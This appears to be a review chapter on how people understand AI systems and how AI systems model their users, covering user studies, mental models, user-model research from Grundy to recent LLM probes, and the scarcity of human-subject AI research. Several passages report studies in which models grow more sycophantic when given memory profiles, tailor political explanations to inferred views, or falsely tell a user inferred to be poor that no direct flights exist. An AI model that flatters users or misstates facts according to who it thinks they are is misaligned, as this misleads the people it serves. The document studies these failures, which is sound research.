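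The results still suggest that two equally accurate models can differ in usefulness if one fails in a way that people can recognise. Developers can check for this when choosing between models. They could also tell users how a system performs on particular kinds of cases, as *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes, so that users have less to learn for themselves.

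### An update that makes results worse

An update to a system can invalidate what users have learned about where it fails. For example, version 1 of a model might get 80 of 100 cases right and fail on 20 of a recognisable kind. Its user handles those 20 personally and gets 18 right. Version 2 makes only ten errors, but they are scattered among the 80 cases that the user leaves to the model, and the user still handles the old 20.

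| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80 right | 90 right |
| 20 cases the user handles | 18 right | 18 right |
| 80 cases the user leaves to the model | 80 right | 70 right |
| User and model together | 98 right | 88 right |

Although the model has improved by ten points, the pair has got worse by ten. This assumes that none of the new errors fall among the old 20. If the errors were spread evenly over all 100 cases, two would fall there and the pair would get 90 right, still well below 98.

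If the user adapted by accepting all of version 2's answers, they would get 90 right. They would also get 90 by handling every case themselves, if they are equally good at all of them. No new habit would bring the score back to 98, because the user can't tell which cases version 2 gets wrong. If the developer had instead fixed ten of the old errors and added no new ones, the user and the system together would have stayed at 98 without the user having to learn anything.

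Bansal and colleagues report that in a related study, an update to a more accurate model could make the team perform worse. They measure an update's "backward compatibility" as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example this is 70 out of 80, or 87.5 per cent. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that developers should keep updates compatible with what users expect. Developers can calculate the measure without any users, so it suits the repeatable tests that machine-learning researchers prefer, but it took research on users to show why the measure might matter.

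### Judging a model from a few answers

The assembly-line workers saw one kind of task again and again. People use a language model for so many things that they can't test it on each, and have to guess from a few answers how it will do elsewhere. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these guesses. They pointed out that a model's performance in use depends on which questions people give it:

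performance in use = sum over questions x of h(x|f) × t(x)

Here h(x|f) is the share of people's use of model f that goes to question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A benchmark fixes the mix of questions in advance, whereas h changes with what people think of the model.

Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. People who see the second model solve an advanced problem will probably trust it with basic ones too. If they ask equal numbers of all three kinds of question, the second model gets two-thirds right. The first model gets everything right if people use it only for arithmetic. The second model answers more kinds of question, so whether its users are worse off depends on how much a wrong answer harms them.

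In an online survey by Vafa and colleagues, each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody revised their estimate, so the researchers searched for pairs where people did.

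Some of the resulting guesses were reasonable but wrong. After seeing the model Llama-2 keep track of players swapping positions in a football match, people expected it to solve a nearly identical problem, but it failed.

The researchers then trained a small language model to predict when people would change their estimates, which it did with an AUC of 0.81. They used its predictions to compare people's likely expectations of eight models with the models' actual answers. For each question the score was

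score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the predicted belief that the answer will be right, and α is how much a wrong answer matters. A person with a given α should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 per cent when α is 1 and 99 per cent when α is 99. The researchers divided each model's total by the highest it could have reached. GPT-4 had the best score at the 50 per cent threshold, 0.569. At 99 per cent it had the worst, 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca scored 0.392.

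Vafa and colleagues concluded that more capable models can do worse in use when mistakes are costly, but their scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. At the 99 per cent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model's wrong answers, not on how many there are. People were predicted to doubt GPT-4's errors slightly less than Alpaca's because GPT-4 made a better impression, but they might still have met fewer errors in total. The two models' scores also differ by little more than one percentage point, and nobody in the study chose tasks for a model.

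### What the model knows and what people think it knows

People can also judge an answer from the way a model explains it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own. For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. For trivia questions, it was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was true. Participants saw only the question, the answer and an explanation.

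The study had 301 participants, who each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o. With the models' usual explanations, the participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones:

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

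On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. This result is less informative, because the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only about half of these questions right, and people used to better results would naturally have expected too much. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people's AUC was so much lower than the models' on the same questions.

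Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Wording helped more. In a second experiment, explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's real confidence, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong.

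When participants chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, however, matched wording did not make their choices more accurate. Most of them knew little about the subjects, and a warning that an answer may be wrong is of little use to someone who has no better answer and cannot look one up. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right 39 per cent of the time.

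### Current models and agents

The models in these experiments are long out of date, but it may still be difficult to tell which of a current model's answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies in which a model's confidence separated right from wrong factual answers with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85. At that level, cutting a model's error rate from 25 to 5 per cent by having it stay silent when unsure would mean withholding more than half of its right answers. Some of the studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the newest models may do better. But even if a model's wording reflects its confidence accurately, users can't learn more from the wording than from the confidence itself.

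*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that poor calibration is especially evident in AI agents, because they must repeatedly decide whether to act, look for more evidence, check their results or ask for help. An overconfident agent may act before its user has seen anything to judge.

People can also be wrong about more things when they use agents. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who uses a .gitignore file to keep certain files out of the shared record of a project. The programmer may assume that a coding agent can't read those files either, and so let it send passwords to an outside company. The example illustrates what could go wrong but doesn't show how often it does.

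### Does a good enough model need a mental model from its user?

The objection that findings about users expire applies here too, since the errors that users learn to predict may soon disappear. Users may then not need to understand the system, just as lift passengers don't need to know how a lift works. In the earlier example, if version 3 got 99 cases right, a user would do best to accept everything. A user who still handled the old 20 cases, because of what they knew about version 1, would bring the result down to 97 or 98.

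The objection is strongest where users know nothing that the model doesn't. They should override a model only where they, or somebody they can ask, would do better, and there are fewer such cases as models improve. The participants who changed the models' answers and did worse are a small example of this, even though those models were wrong about half the time. People may also stop checking a model that is nearly always right, but for many tasks that would be reasonable.

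Even an AI model with flawless medical knowledge can give the wrong advice if it lacks information that the doctor has. Bansal and colleagues mention a doctor who knows that a patient isn't taking their tablets when the medical record doesn't show it. The doctor needs to know what information the model has, even if they no longer need to know which diseases it gets wrong.

Norman's calculator users had little reason to doubt their machines' arithmetic, but they had trouble because they weren't sure what a key would erase. Similarly, a coding agent could write perfect code and still send out files that its user thought were private. Better answers reduce the need to predict errors, but people still have to predict what a system will do with their instructions and data. The experiments by Bansal, Vafa, Steyvers and their colleagues mainly tested whether people could predict errors, so they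 provide little evidence about whether people can make these other predictions.

Developers could take over part of this work by building systems that ask for missing facts and warn users before doing something unexpected. To do that well, a system needs some representation of what its user knows and expects.

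## What an AI system represents about its user: research on user models

A system that asks for missing facts has to keep track of what its user has already told it, and one that warns of surprises has to predict what would surprise that person. Researchers have built user models for such purposes since the 1970s. Most of these systems start with a guess about the user, record a confidence level for it, and revise both as the user does more. Language models can guess at almost anything about their users, including things the users would rather keep private, and users often can't find out what the guesses are.

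### Grundy the librarian

*User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) describes Grundy, a program that recommended novels. Grundy's only information about people was what they typed, whereas a librarian meeting a stranger can see roughly how old they are and how they dress. The program asked new users for a few words about themselves and used stereotypes to fill in the rest.

Each stereotype was a list of traits, most with a value from −5 to 5 and a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. The "feminist" stereotype, for example, set piety at −5 with a rating of 800. When several stereotypes fitted one person, Grundy averaged their values, giving more weight to those with higher ratings. If another stereotype had set the same woman's piety at 1 with a rating of 400, the result would have been

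(−5 × 800 + 1 × 400) / (800 + 400) = −3

Grundy also stored the reasons for each value, so it could trace a bad recommendation to its source. A user called John described himself as Jewish, among other things. Grundy inferred from that word that he was politically liberal and interested in religion, and it recommended a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun. John didn't like the sound of it, so Grundy went through its reasons one at a time, starting with the least certain. It found that he had no interest in the relationship between man and God, and changed that entry.

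Feedback changed the stereotypes too. The stereotype for men originally predicted a taste for fast, suspenseful books, but its values for speed and suspense fell as Grundy interacted with men who also liked philosophical novels and literary classics.

Rich tested Grundy on 23 people and compared its choices with books picked at random. The participants liked the sound of 102 of Grundy's 141 suggestions (72 per cent) and 54 of the 114 random ones (47 per cent). Better choices of books probably don't explain the whole difference, because Grundy also used its user model to decide which features of a book to mention, whereas for the random books it mentioned random features. Rich measured only whether a book sounded good, not whether anyone enjoyed reading it.

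Rich called a user model explicit if users build it themselves, for instance by filling in a profile, and implicit if the system infers it from their behaviour. Grundy's user models were mainly implicit. Rich thought people would find writing their own models annoying, and cited psychological experiments suggesting that people describe themselves unreliably.

### Students and spreadsheet users

Self-description is especially unreliable in teaching, because a student can't report a misunderstanding that they don't know they have. Tutoring software can estimate what the student knows from their answers instead. Suppose a tutor starts with a probability of 0.5 that a student can add fractions. Students who can add them get a certain question right 90 per cent of the time, and those who can't get it right 20 per cent of the time by luck. If this student gets it right, Bayes' rule gives

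P(can add fractions | right answer) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82

A wrong answer would have lowered the probability to 0.11. When many skills depend on one another, researchers connect the probabilities in a Bayesian network, which specifies how each probability depends on the others. The survey *User Modeling and User Profiling* (2024) describes student models of this kind that combine experts' knowledge with learning techniques.

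Microsoft's Lumière project, which began in 1993, applied the same mathematics to people struggling with Excel. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998), in *The Lumière Project*, started with Wizard of Oz studies, in which hidden experts watched a user's screen and typed advice as if they were a help system.

The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but often only after a period of confusion. Their bad advice was surprisingly harmful. Users took it seriously and tried whatever feature it mentioned. The experts saw this as a sign that they had guessed right, so they gave more of the same advice. A program that learns from what users click on could make the same mistake.

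The studies also showed which clues the experts relied on, such as a user opening one menu after another, undoing an action or suddenly stopping. Horvitz and colleagues built these clues into a Bayesian network. For example, a pause raised the estimated probability that the user wanted help, but the network also allowed for an unrelated distraction.

In 1997 Microsoft released a descendant of Lumière as the Office Assistant, whose best-known character was an animated paperclip. It kept the Bayesian analysis but dropped much of what made Lumière's user model personal:

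| | Lumière prototype | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 40 problems in Excel | Up to thousands of goals in each program |
| Evidence from actions | Patterns over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| Typed questions | Combined with evidence from actions | Analysed separately |
| Record of the user's skills | Yes | No |
| Unrequested help | When the user probably wanted it | When simple rules called for a tip |

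Lumière's users could also use a slider to set how often it interrupted them. If they ignored an offer of help, the window closed by itself with a short apology.

The Assistant became notorious for interrupting people with rule-based tips. The Bayesian user model didn't produce these tips and worked only when somebody asked for help. In *Lumiere Project*, his account of the work, Horvitz recalls that his team had worried the tips would be distracting. He had an interest in defending the research, and he reports no trial in which users found Lumière's interruptions less annoying. The episode is therefore weak evidence for or against user models.

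### When to act without being asked

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) developed the idea behind Lumière's threshold into a general rule, offering it as a way to combine the direct control that Shneiderman favoured with the agents that Maes built. His example was LookOut, a program that read incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and then decided whether to open the calendar.

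Let p be the probability that the user has the goal. The decision depends on p and on four utilities, which measure how good each outcome is for the user:

value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

value of holding back = p × u(hold back, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(hold back, unwanted)

The system should act when acting has the higher value. Setting the two values equal and solving for p gives the threshold

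p* = C / (C + B)

C is the loss from a needless interruption, u(hold back, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted), and B is the benefit of welcome help, u(act, wanted) − u(hold back, wanted).

Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants help and 0 if not. Holding back is worth 1 if the user doesn't want help and 0.4 if they do, since they can still open the calendar themselves. Then C, the loss from acting when the user doesn't want help, is 1, and B, the gain from acting when they do, is 0.6. The system should act when p, the probability that the user wants help, is above 1/1.6, or 0.625. At a probability of 0.7, for instance, acting is worth 0.7 and holding back 0.58.

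The threshold changes with the situation:

| Situation | Unwanted action | No action when help was wanted | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0 | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| User is concentrating on something else | −1 | 0.4 | 0.77 |
| User is in a hurry | 0 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| Help appears in a small window that is easy to ignore | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

Horvitz put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, but they can also be negative, because only the differences between them affect the threshold. The more disruptive an interruption is, the surer the system has to be before it acts, so a designer who makes interruptions less disruptive can let it act on weaker evidence.

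The system can also ask whether the user wants help. Suppose asking has a utility of 0.8 when the user wants help and 0.7 when they don't. With the original values for acting and doing nothing, the system should do nothing if the probability that the user wants help is below 0.43, ask if it is between 0.43 and 0.78, and act if it is higher. LookOut's users could set the utilities or the thresholds themselves.

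The rule works only if the probability is right. A system that estimates 0.7 when the true figure is 0.5 will act, although holding back would be worth 0.7 and acting only 0.5. The rule also needs utilities, and the obvious source is the people whose time is at stake. For example, Horvitz's team recorded how long several users read an email before opening the calendar. People took longer over longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers accordingly.

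### What a language model infers

Rich and Horvitz decided what their programs would represent about users. Nobody specifies this for a language model, so researchers have to look for a user model inside it. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social class from the internal activity of a version of Meta's Llama 2.

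The researchers had no suitable set of real conversations labelled with users' attributes, so they had language models play users with assigned attributes. The best probes of Llama 2's internals identified these attributes with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. But in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a simple classifier that saw only the wording of the users' messages scored 91 to 98 per cent on the same conversations. The wording alone was enough to identify most of the attributes, so the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether Llama 2 has a user model.

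Chen and colleagues got better evidence by changing the chatbot's internal activity and seeing how its answers changed. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions, shifting the activity towards one kind of user and then towards a contrasting kind. GPT-4 matched the answers to the right kind of user at least 93 per cent of the time. In one case, the chatbot had suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers set the user's class to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

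Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, avoided some of the problems with role-played users by including about 27,000 real conversations in their data. They asked three small models multiple-choice questions about the user in each conversation, then tried to recover the models' answers from their internal activity. This measured how well they could recover a model's guess about the user, not whether the guess was true.

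Probes trained on prompts that stated or strongly hinted at a user's attributes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on that same kind of conversation. A developer who tested a probe only on artificial prompts would greatly overestimate how well it works on natural conversations. Holmov and colleagues also found that changing a model's representation of the user's intentions could change whether it refused a request.

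Chen and colleagues then showed people the guesses in a dashboard called TalkTuner. It displayed the four attributes beside the chat, each with a confidence level, and let users change them. Nineteen people used it to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the display was right about their age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average. Over all turns, it was right 70 per cent of the time for men and 59 per cent for women.

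One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the display gave his gender as female. Although the display was wrong about him, it correctly explained the chatbot's behaviour, which a user needs to understand to fix the problem. In a single session, participants also found faults that the researchers had not expected. When one of them asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and then set his class towards low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. A test for stereotypes could have missed this, because people can test only for the stereotypes they have thought of.

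### A user model of everything on the screen

TalkTuner shows four attributes of the user, whereas the system in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) records anything it can infer from a person's screen, email or notifications. It writes its guesses as sentences, each with a confidence level, for example that the user is going to a friend's wedding (high) and needs to rent a suit (lower). As it sees more, it retrieves related guesses and revises them. It also estimates how soon each guess will go out of date, because some facts, such as being a PhD student, last longer than others, such as eating an ice cream.

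Eighteen people gave the system their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76 per cent as accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. Shaikh and colleagues also calculated the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). Lower is better, and the system scored 0.17. They call this well calibrated, but a system that gave every statement a confidence of 76 per cent would have scored 0.18, so the confidence figures added little information overall beyond the average accuracy.

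Five people then used Gumbo, an assistant built on the system, for five days while it monitored their screens. They rated 79 per cent of the sampled statements as accurate, but the Brier score rose to 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that would result from giving every statement a confidence of 50 per cent. The errors came from confidence values that were too low. This is safer than overconfidence in an assistant that might interrupt, but the values are a poor basis for a threshold.

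Gumbo used Horvitz's rule to decide which suggestions to show, with a language model estimating the probabilities, benefits and drawbacks. Too many suggestions still got through. The rule applies to each interruption separately, although a tenth interruption in an hour is more annoying than the first, so Shaikh and colleagues limited Gumbo to one suggestion a minute.

Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. For one participant, Gumbo planned a move to another city, having worked out the budget, date and roommate. About a fifth of its suggestions were promising, but it failed to carry them out. Two of the five participants wanted to keep the system. All five knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, so they may have been unusually trusting and kind.

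### Memory and flattery

Many chat products now have a memory, which condenses past conversations into a profile and supplies it to the model with later requests. This saves users from having to explain themselves repeatedly. Models can infer preferences that users haven't stated, although *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that their success varied a good deal by task. Information about what a user likes to hear may also make a model more sycophantic.

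Jain, Park and colleagues tested this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot for two weeks, making 90 requests each on average. The researchers then gave five models either a student's conversations or a memory profile made from them, and had the models give personal advice. With a profile, overly agreeable answers increased by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Scout did not change significantly, though Llama became more agreeable when given the conversations instead.

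The students also judged how well two of the models had inferred their politics. 71 per cent rated GPT-4.1 Mini at least somewhat accurate, and 45 per cent said the same of Claude Sonnet 4. The models' explanations of political topics moved towards a student's own views only when the model had inferred those views correctly, so in this case a more accurate user model made the problem worse.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted agreement as inappropriate only when the facts or the situation didn't justify it, since the user may be right. They wrote 3,298 messages as if from particular invented people, designed to draw inappropriate agreement from a model, and gave them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the supposed sender. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage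 points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase seems to come from the match between the person and the message.

The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so memory evidently need not make a model much more flattering. Even without a profile, the models' rates ran from 0.2 to 48 per cent, so the choice of model mattered more than the profile. Because the senders were invented, these figures are a poor guide to how often real users get flattering answers, but other developers can easily rerun the test on a new model. *OP-Bench* (2026) offers a similar test for assistants with memory. It also checks whether they confirm a "memory" that was never in the store, a fault that only such assistants can have.

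### Privacy, stereotypes and persuasion

Unlike an explicit user model, which contains only what the user chose to enter, an implicit one may contain things the user never meant to reveal and information about people who never used the system. Shaikh and colleagues added a filter meant to remove information the user wouldn't expect the system to keep, but participants still flagged 7 of 180 statements as violating their privacy. One was surprised to see friends' names, and another objected to claims about their own interests that the system had taken from a phishing email.

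Shaikh and colleagues want such user models to run on the user's own computer, which would at least keep the information away from advertisers, but in their trials the language models ran on servers the researchers controlled. Commercial assistants may collect more. Jain and colleagues note that Gemini can use a person's search history and that Meta's AI app can use their activity on Facebook and Instagram. Turning off memory removes the stored profile, but a language model can still infer a user's age or class from the current conversation.

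Stereotyping is a more fundamental objection to implicit models, because inferring something about a stranger means relying on what similar people are like. Rich defended stereotypes by arguing that they are only a starting point, and that a program can give them up more easily than a person can. But Rich also noticed that early guesses have more effect than later ones, because they influence which questions the system asks next. Some women who used TalkTuner complained that they got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

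Refusing to model individuals wouldn't solve this, because the system would still make assumptions about a typical user that suit some people better than others. Some users also want a conventional answer. The man who got suggestions for dresses would have been happy with stereotypical advice for men. An explicit user model lets him ask for that advice, but a system with an implicit model may give it to people who don't want it.

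Kumar and Garrabrant warned that knowing what people want is close to knowing how to manipulate them. Shaikh and colleagues list persuasion, advertising and surveillance among the risks of their system, and recommend controlling and auditing any outside access to it. Those safeguards would do little if an assistant's own developer profits from keeping people in conversation. Explicit profiles are only partly safer, since a one-paragraph profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested.

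There is little direct evidence on whether a user model makes a system more persuasive, and neither Chen and colleagues nor Shaikh and colleagues tested this. The flattery results suggest one way it could, because a profile can make answers more agreeable, and Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable answers leave people surer that they were in the right. But these findings come from separate experiments, and most people with a profile may be able to resist a flattering answer.

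### Seeing and correcting the model

Many of these objections would be weaker if users could see and change what a system has inferred about them. Users can easily do this with an explicit model, since they wrote it. With an implicit model, it depends on how the system stores its inferences. Shaikh and colleagues' system stores them as sentences that a user can read, edit or delete, along with the reasons for them. Inside a language model, the inferences are patterns of numbers, and users can see only the output of a probe, which may be wrong.

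Correcting those patterns is also imprecise. When Holmov and colleagues tried to change one attribute in a Llama model, they succeeded 78 per cent of the time but also changed each of the other attributes 37 per cent of the time on average. A user who corrected their age on a dashboard like this might alter the chatbot's guess about their education without knowing it.

People don't always like seeing what a system has inferred about them. Five TalkTuner users found it uncomfortable to watch a chatbot assess them, and one pointed out that a poor person might not like having to set their own class to low. Gumbo correctly told one participant that they were unhappy at work. Another participant said they would hide statements about their abilities, even accurate ones, and see only the suggestions. Hiding the statements would spare people's feelings but make mistakes harder to catch. TalkTuner's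 users still wanted the display, rating their wish to see it at 6.1 out of 7 on average.

These were mostly students and researchers trying something new for an hour or a few days. It's much less clear whether ordinary users would keep checking a profile after the system had worked well for months, especially since two of Gumbo's five users sometimes forgot within days that it was watching. A larger trial might have helped, but the university's ethics board capped Shaikh and colleagues' study at five participants to limit the harm that Gumbo's mistakes could do.

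## What researchers say keeps them from studying people

AI researchers may think studying users is worthwhile but seldom do it because they lack the time, money or permission. The ethics board for Gumbo's trial, for example, capped it at five participants. If these obstacles are the reason, universities and funders could address the shortage of human research (research that collects new data from people by experiment, survey, interview or observation) without first settling the arguments about its value.

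### How rare the research is

McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to read the papers from AAAI and NeurIPS, two of the main AI conferences. About 9 per cent of those from 2021 to 2023 involved new data from people. At IEEE VIS, a conference on data visualisation, the figure for 2024 and 2025 was 74 per cent, according to *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026). A technical field can change its habits, as visualisation did. Only 10 to 30 per cent of papers at the original Vis conference once involved people, but by 2012 more than half did.

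Tests of AI safety have involved people even less often. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divided such tests into three layers: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. Weidinger and colleagues called tests of the last two layers "rare". A follow-up, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), covered more than 200 evaluations published up to December 2023, most of which looked only at a system's outputs. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) took 11 studies from this collection for *Beyond Static AI Evaluations*, their review of safety studies of people using language models. That suggests about one evaluation in twenty studied people using a model, though the collection also covers image and audio systems, and Ibrahim and colleagues added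 ten more studies they knew of.

The lowest figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025). In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and confirmed a test with people in only 128 of them, or 0.7 per cent. This is almost certainly too low, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", the term many researchers use. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers in which one in five had tested with users, which is much closer to the 11 per cent in the explainability survey mentioned earlier.

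People appear more often in research on generating text, but mostly as raters of outputs. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers. Between 2020 and 2025, the share with human evaluation fell from 51 to 43 per cent, while the share that used a language model as the judge rose from almost nothing to 46 per cent. Only 16 per cent of the 2025 papers checked such a judge against people. Cheap language-model judges may therefore be displacing even this modest form of human research.

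Medical-imaging researchers sometimes simulate the user. *It's time to talk human-centered research at MICCAI* (Cho, Gomez Caballero and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six years of papers from MICCAI, a medical-imaging conference. According to the summary in *Thirty-Five Interactive Systems, Simulated Users* (Maier, 2026), the review used a keyword search and a manual check to find 118 papers that tested with people, used data on people's behaviour or dealt with design for users. Thirty-five papers presented interactive systems, which respond to a doctor's clicks or scribbles, but tested them only with simulated input.

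About 47 per cent of the papers on computer-assisted surgery and similar procedures ran user studies, compared with 26 per cent of those on image analysis. Cho and colleagues explain the difference by saying that a surgeon works with the system under time pressure and is hard to leave out, whereas a radiologist often reads the image later. These percentages cover only the 118 papers, so they don't show how common user studies are at MICCAI as a whole.

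### Asking the researchers

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics why researchers leave people out of their studies, and interviewed 17 of them. They recruited mainly from a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and through social media and by contacting researchers who had written influential papers. The sample included 32 technical researchers, who train, test or interpret models; 26 sociotechnical researchers, from fields such as HCI and psychology; 25 who worked on governance; and 10 who worked on philosophy and ethical theory.

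All four groups said they would do more of every kind of human research that Bo and colleagues asked about, including interviews, experiments and field studies. But the question was how useful the research would be if the respondent did it, and it is easy to give a high rating. Someone who rated field studies highly might still spend a new grant on computing time.

A different part of the survey made respondents compare methods. It described four risks and asked how useful various approaches to each would be, on a five-point scale. For biased decisions, for instance, one option was to test whether a more transparent system made human judges fairer, and another was to run the system on bias benchmarks. Bo and colleagues then modelled how much higher each person rated the human methods than the others. Technical researchers' preference for human methods was 0.32 points weaker than that of sociotechnical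 researchers (p = .017). In both groups it was weaker by 0.38 for less serious risks and by 0.33 for risks that lay further in the future. Adding up these estimates gives the preference for each risk:

| Risk | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions (serious, present) | +0.74 | +0.42 |
| Human extinction (serious, future) | +0.41 | +0.09 |
| Loss of programming skills (less serious, present) | +0.36 | +0.04 |
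| Loss of languages (less serious, future) | +0.03 | −0.29 |

By this estimate, technical researchers favour human methods for biased decisions and are close to neutral on two of the other risks. They are less keen on these methods than their sociotechnical colleagues, but hardly hostile. The result for extinction doesn't mean they want user studies of that risk, because one of the approaches offered was to interview teams that had deployed powerful systems.

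Technical researchers also collaborated least with other disciplines, which may help explain the difference. Some interviewees with technical backgrounds knew little about qualitative methods, and one thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Others saw the limits of their own methods. One said "the really hard part is actually defining what is a bad output", a step they had taken for granted in their own work.

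### Time, money and participants

Bo and colleagues asked how severely various obstacles had affected respondents' ability to do human research, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact):

| Obstacle | All respondents | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators or advisers | 1.7 | 1.7 |
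| Uncertainty about how to do it | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Doubts about its robustness or usefulness | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Difficulty with ethics rules | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Concern about getting published | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Concern about career | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Technical researchers rated doubts about robustness or usefulness at only 1.1 as an obstacle to studying people. The rating would probably have been higher if they were avoiding human research because they expected its findings to become outdated, or because they thought users were irrelevant to the worst dangers. The low rating gives some support to the practical explanation, although people who hold those views strongly were less likely to answer the survey.

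The interviews give some idea of the costs. One researcher planned a $300,000 neuroscience study, by their estimate, of people interacting with AI, but had to abandon it after losing a grant. Another put computational work at under $1,000 a paper. These are two people's estimates, and they compare an expensive kind of human study with a cheap kind of computational one. Liu and colleagues' debate experiment would have cost roughly $1,800 in payments to its judges, excluding the researchers' time.

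Time may be harder to save. Researchers have to design the study, wait for ethics approval and find suitable people. One interviewee had to recruit several times because scammers kept signing up for a study that needed very specific qualifications. Three interviewees who worked on health had trouble reaching medical specialists or patients. A governance researcher guessed that a field study might take ten times as long as other work and still be smaller, because it depends on building a relationship with the organisation. Online workers and students are easier to find, but they may be poor stand-ins for doctors or pilots.

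But "lack of time" is an ambiguous answer, since a researcher with no time for a user study usually has time for some other project. One interviewee described a colleague who ran large studies with people and wanted to go back to benchmarks, where "you can spend a few months and get a good result". If both kinds of work lead to a similar paper, a researcher who chooses the quicker one is responding to incentives, even if they call it a lack of time.

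### Careers and advisers

The career and publication ratings were the two lowest among technical researchers, the group one would expect to worry most about such incentives. This counts against a simple version of the incentive explanation, in which researchers would like to study people but fear that it would ruin their prospects.

Some interviewees nevertheless described considerable pressure. One had mentors who opposed working with human subjects, and two were at institutions whose leaders didn't recognise the value of empirical methods. Another, whose adviser wanted only to improve benchmark scores and achieve AGI, planned to fit the work they cared about into a thesis that still looked like AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "'woman' research" and to take her less seriously as a theorist.

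All five of these accounts came from students, or from people describing their time as one.

There were four students in all, since the woman in the theoretical group also belonged to one of the two institutions. Students made up only 29 per cent of survey respondents, so an average rating could easily hide a serious problem among them. They depend on an adviser for money, contacts and approval, so an adviser's disdain is riskier for them to ignore than a colleague's is for an established researcher. Four people can't show how common the problem is, but an adviser who steers students away from studying people also affects what they will know how to do later.

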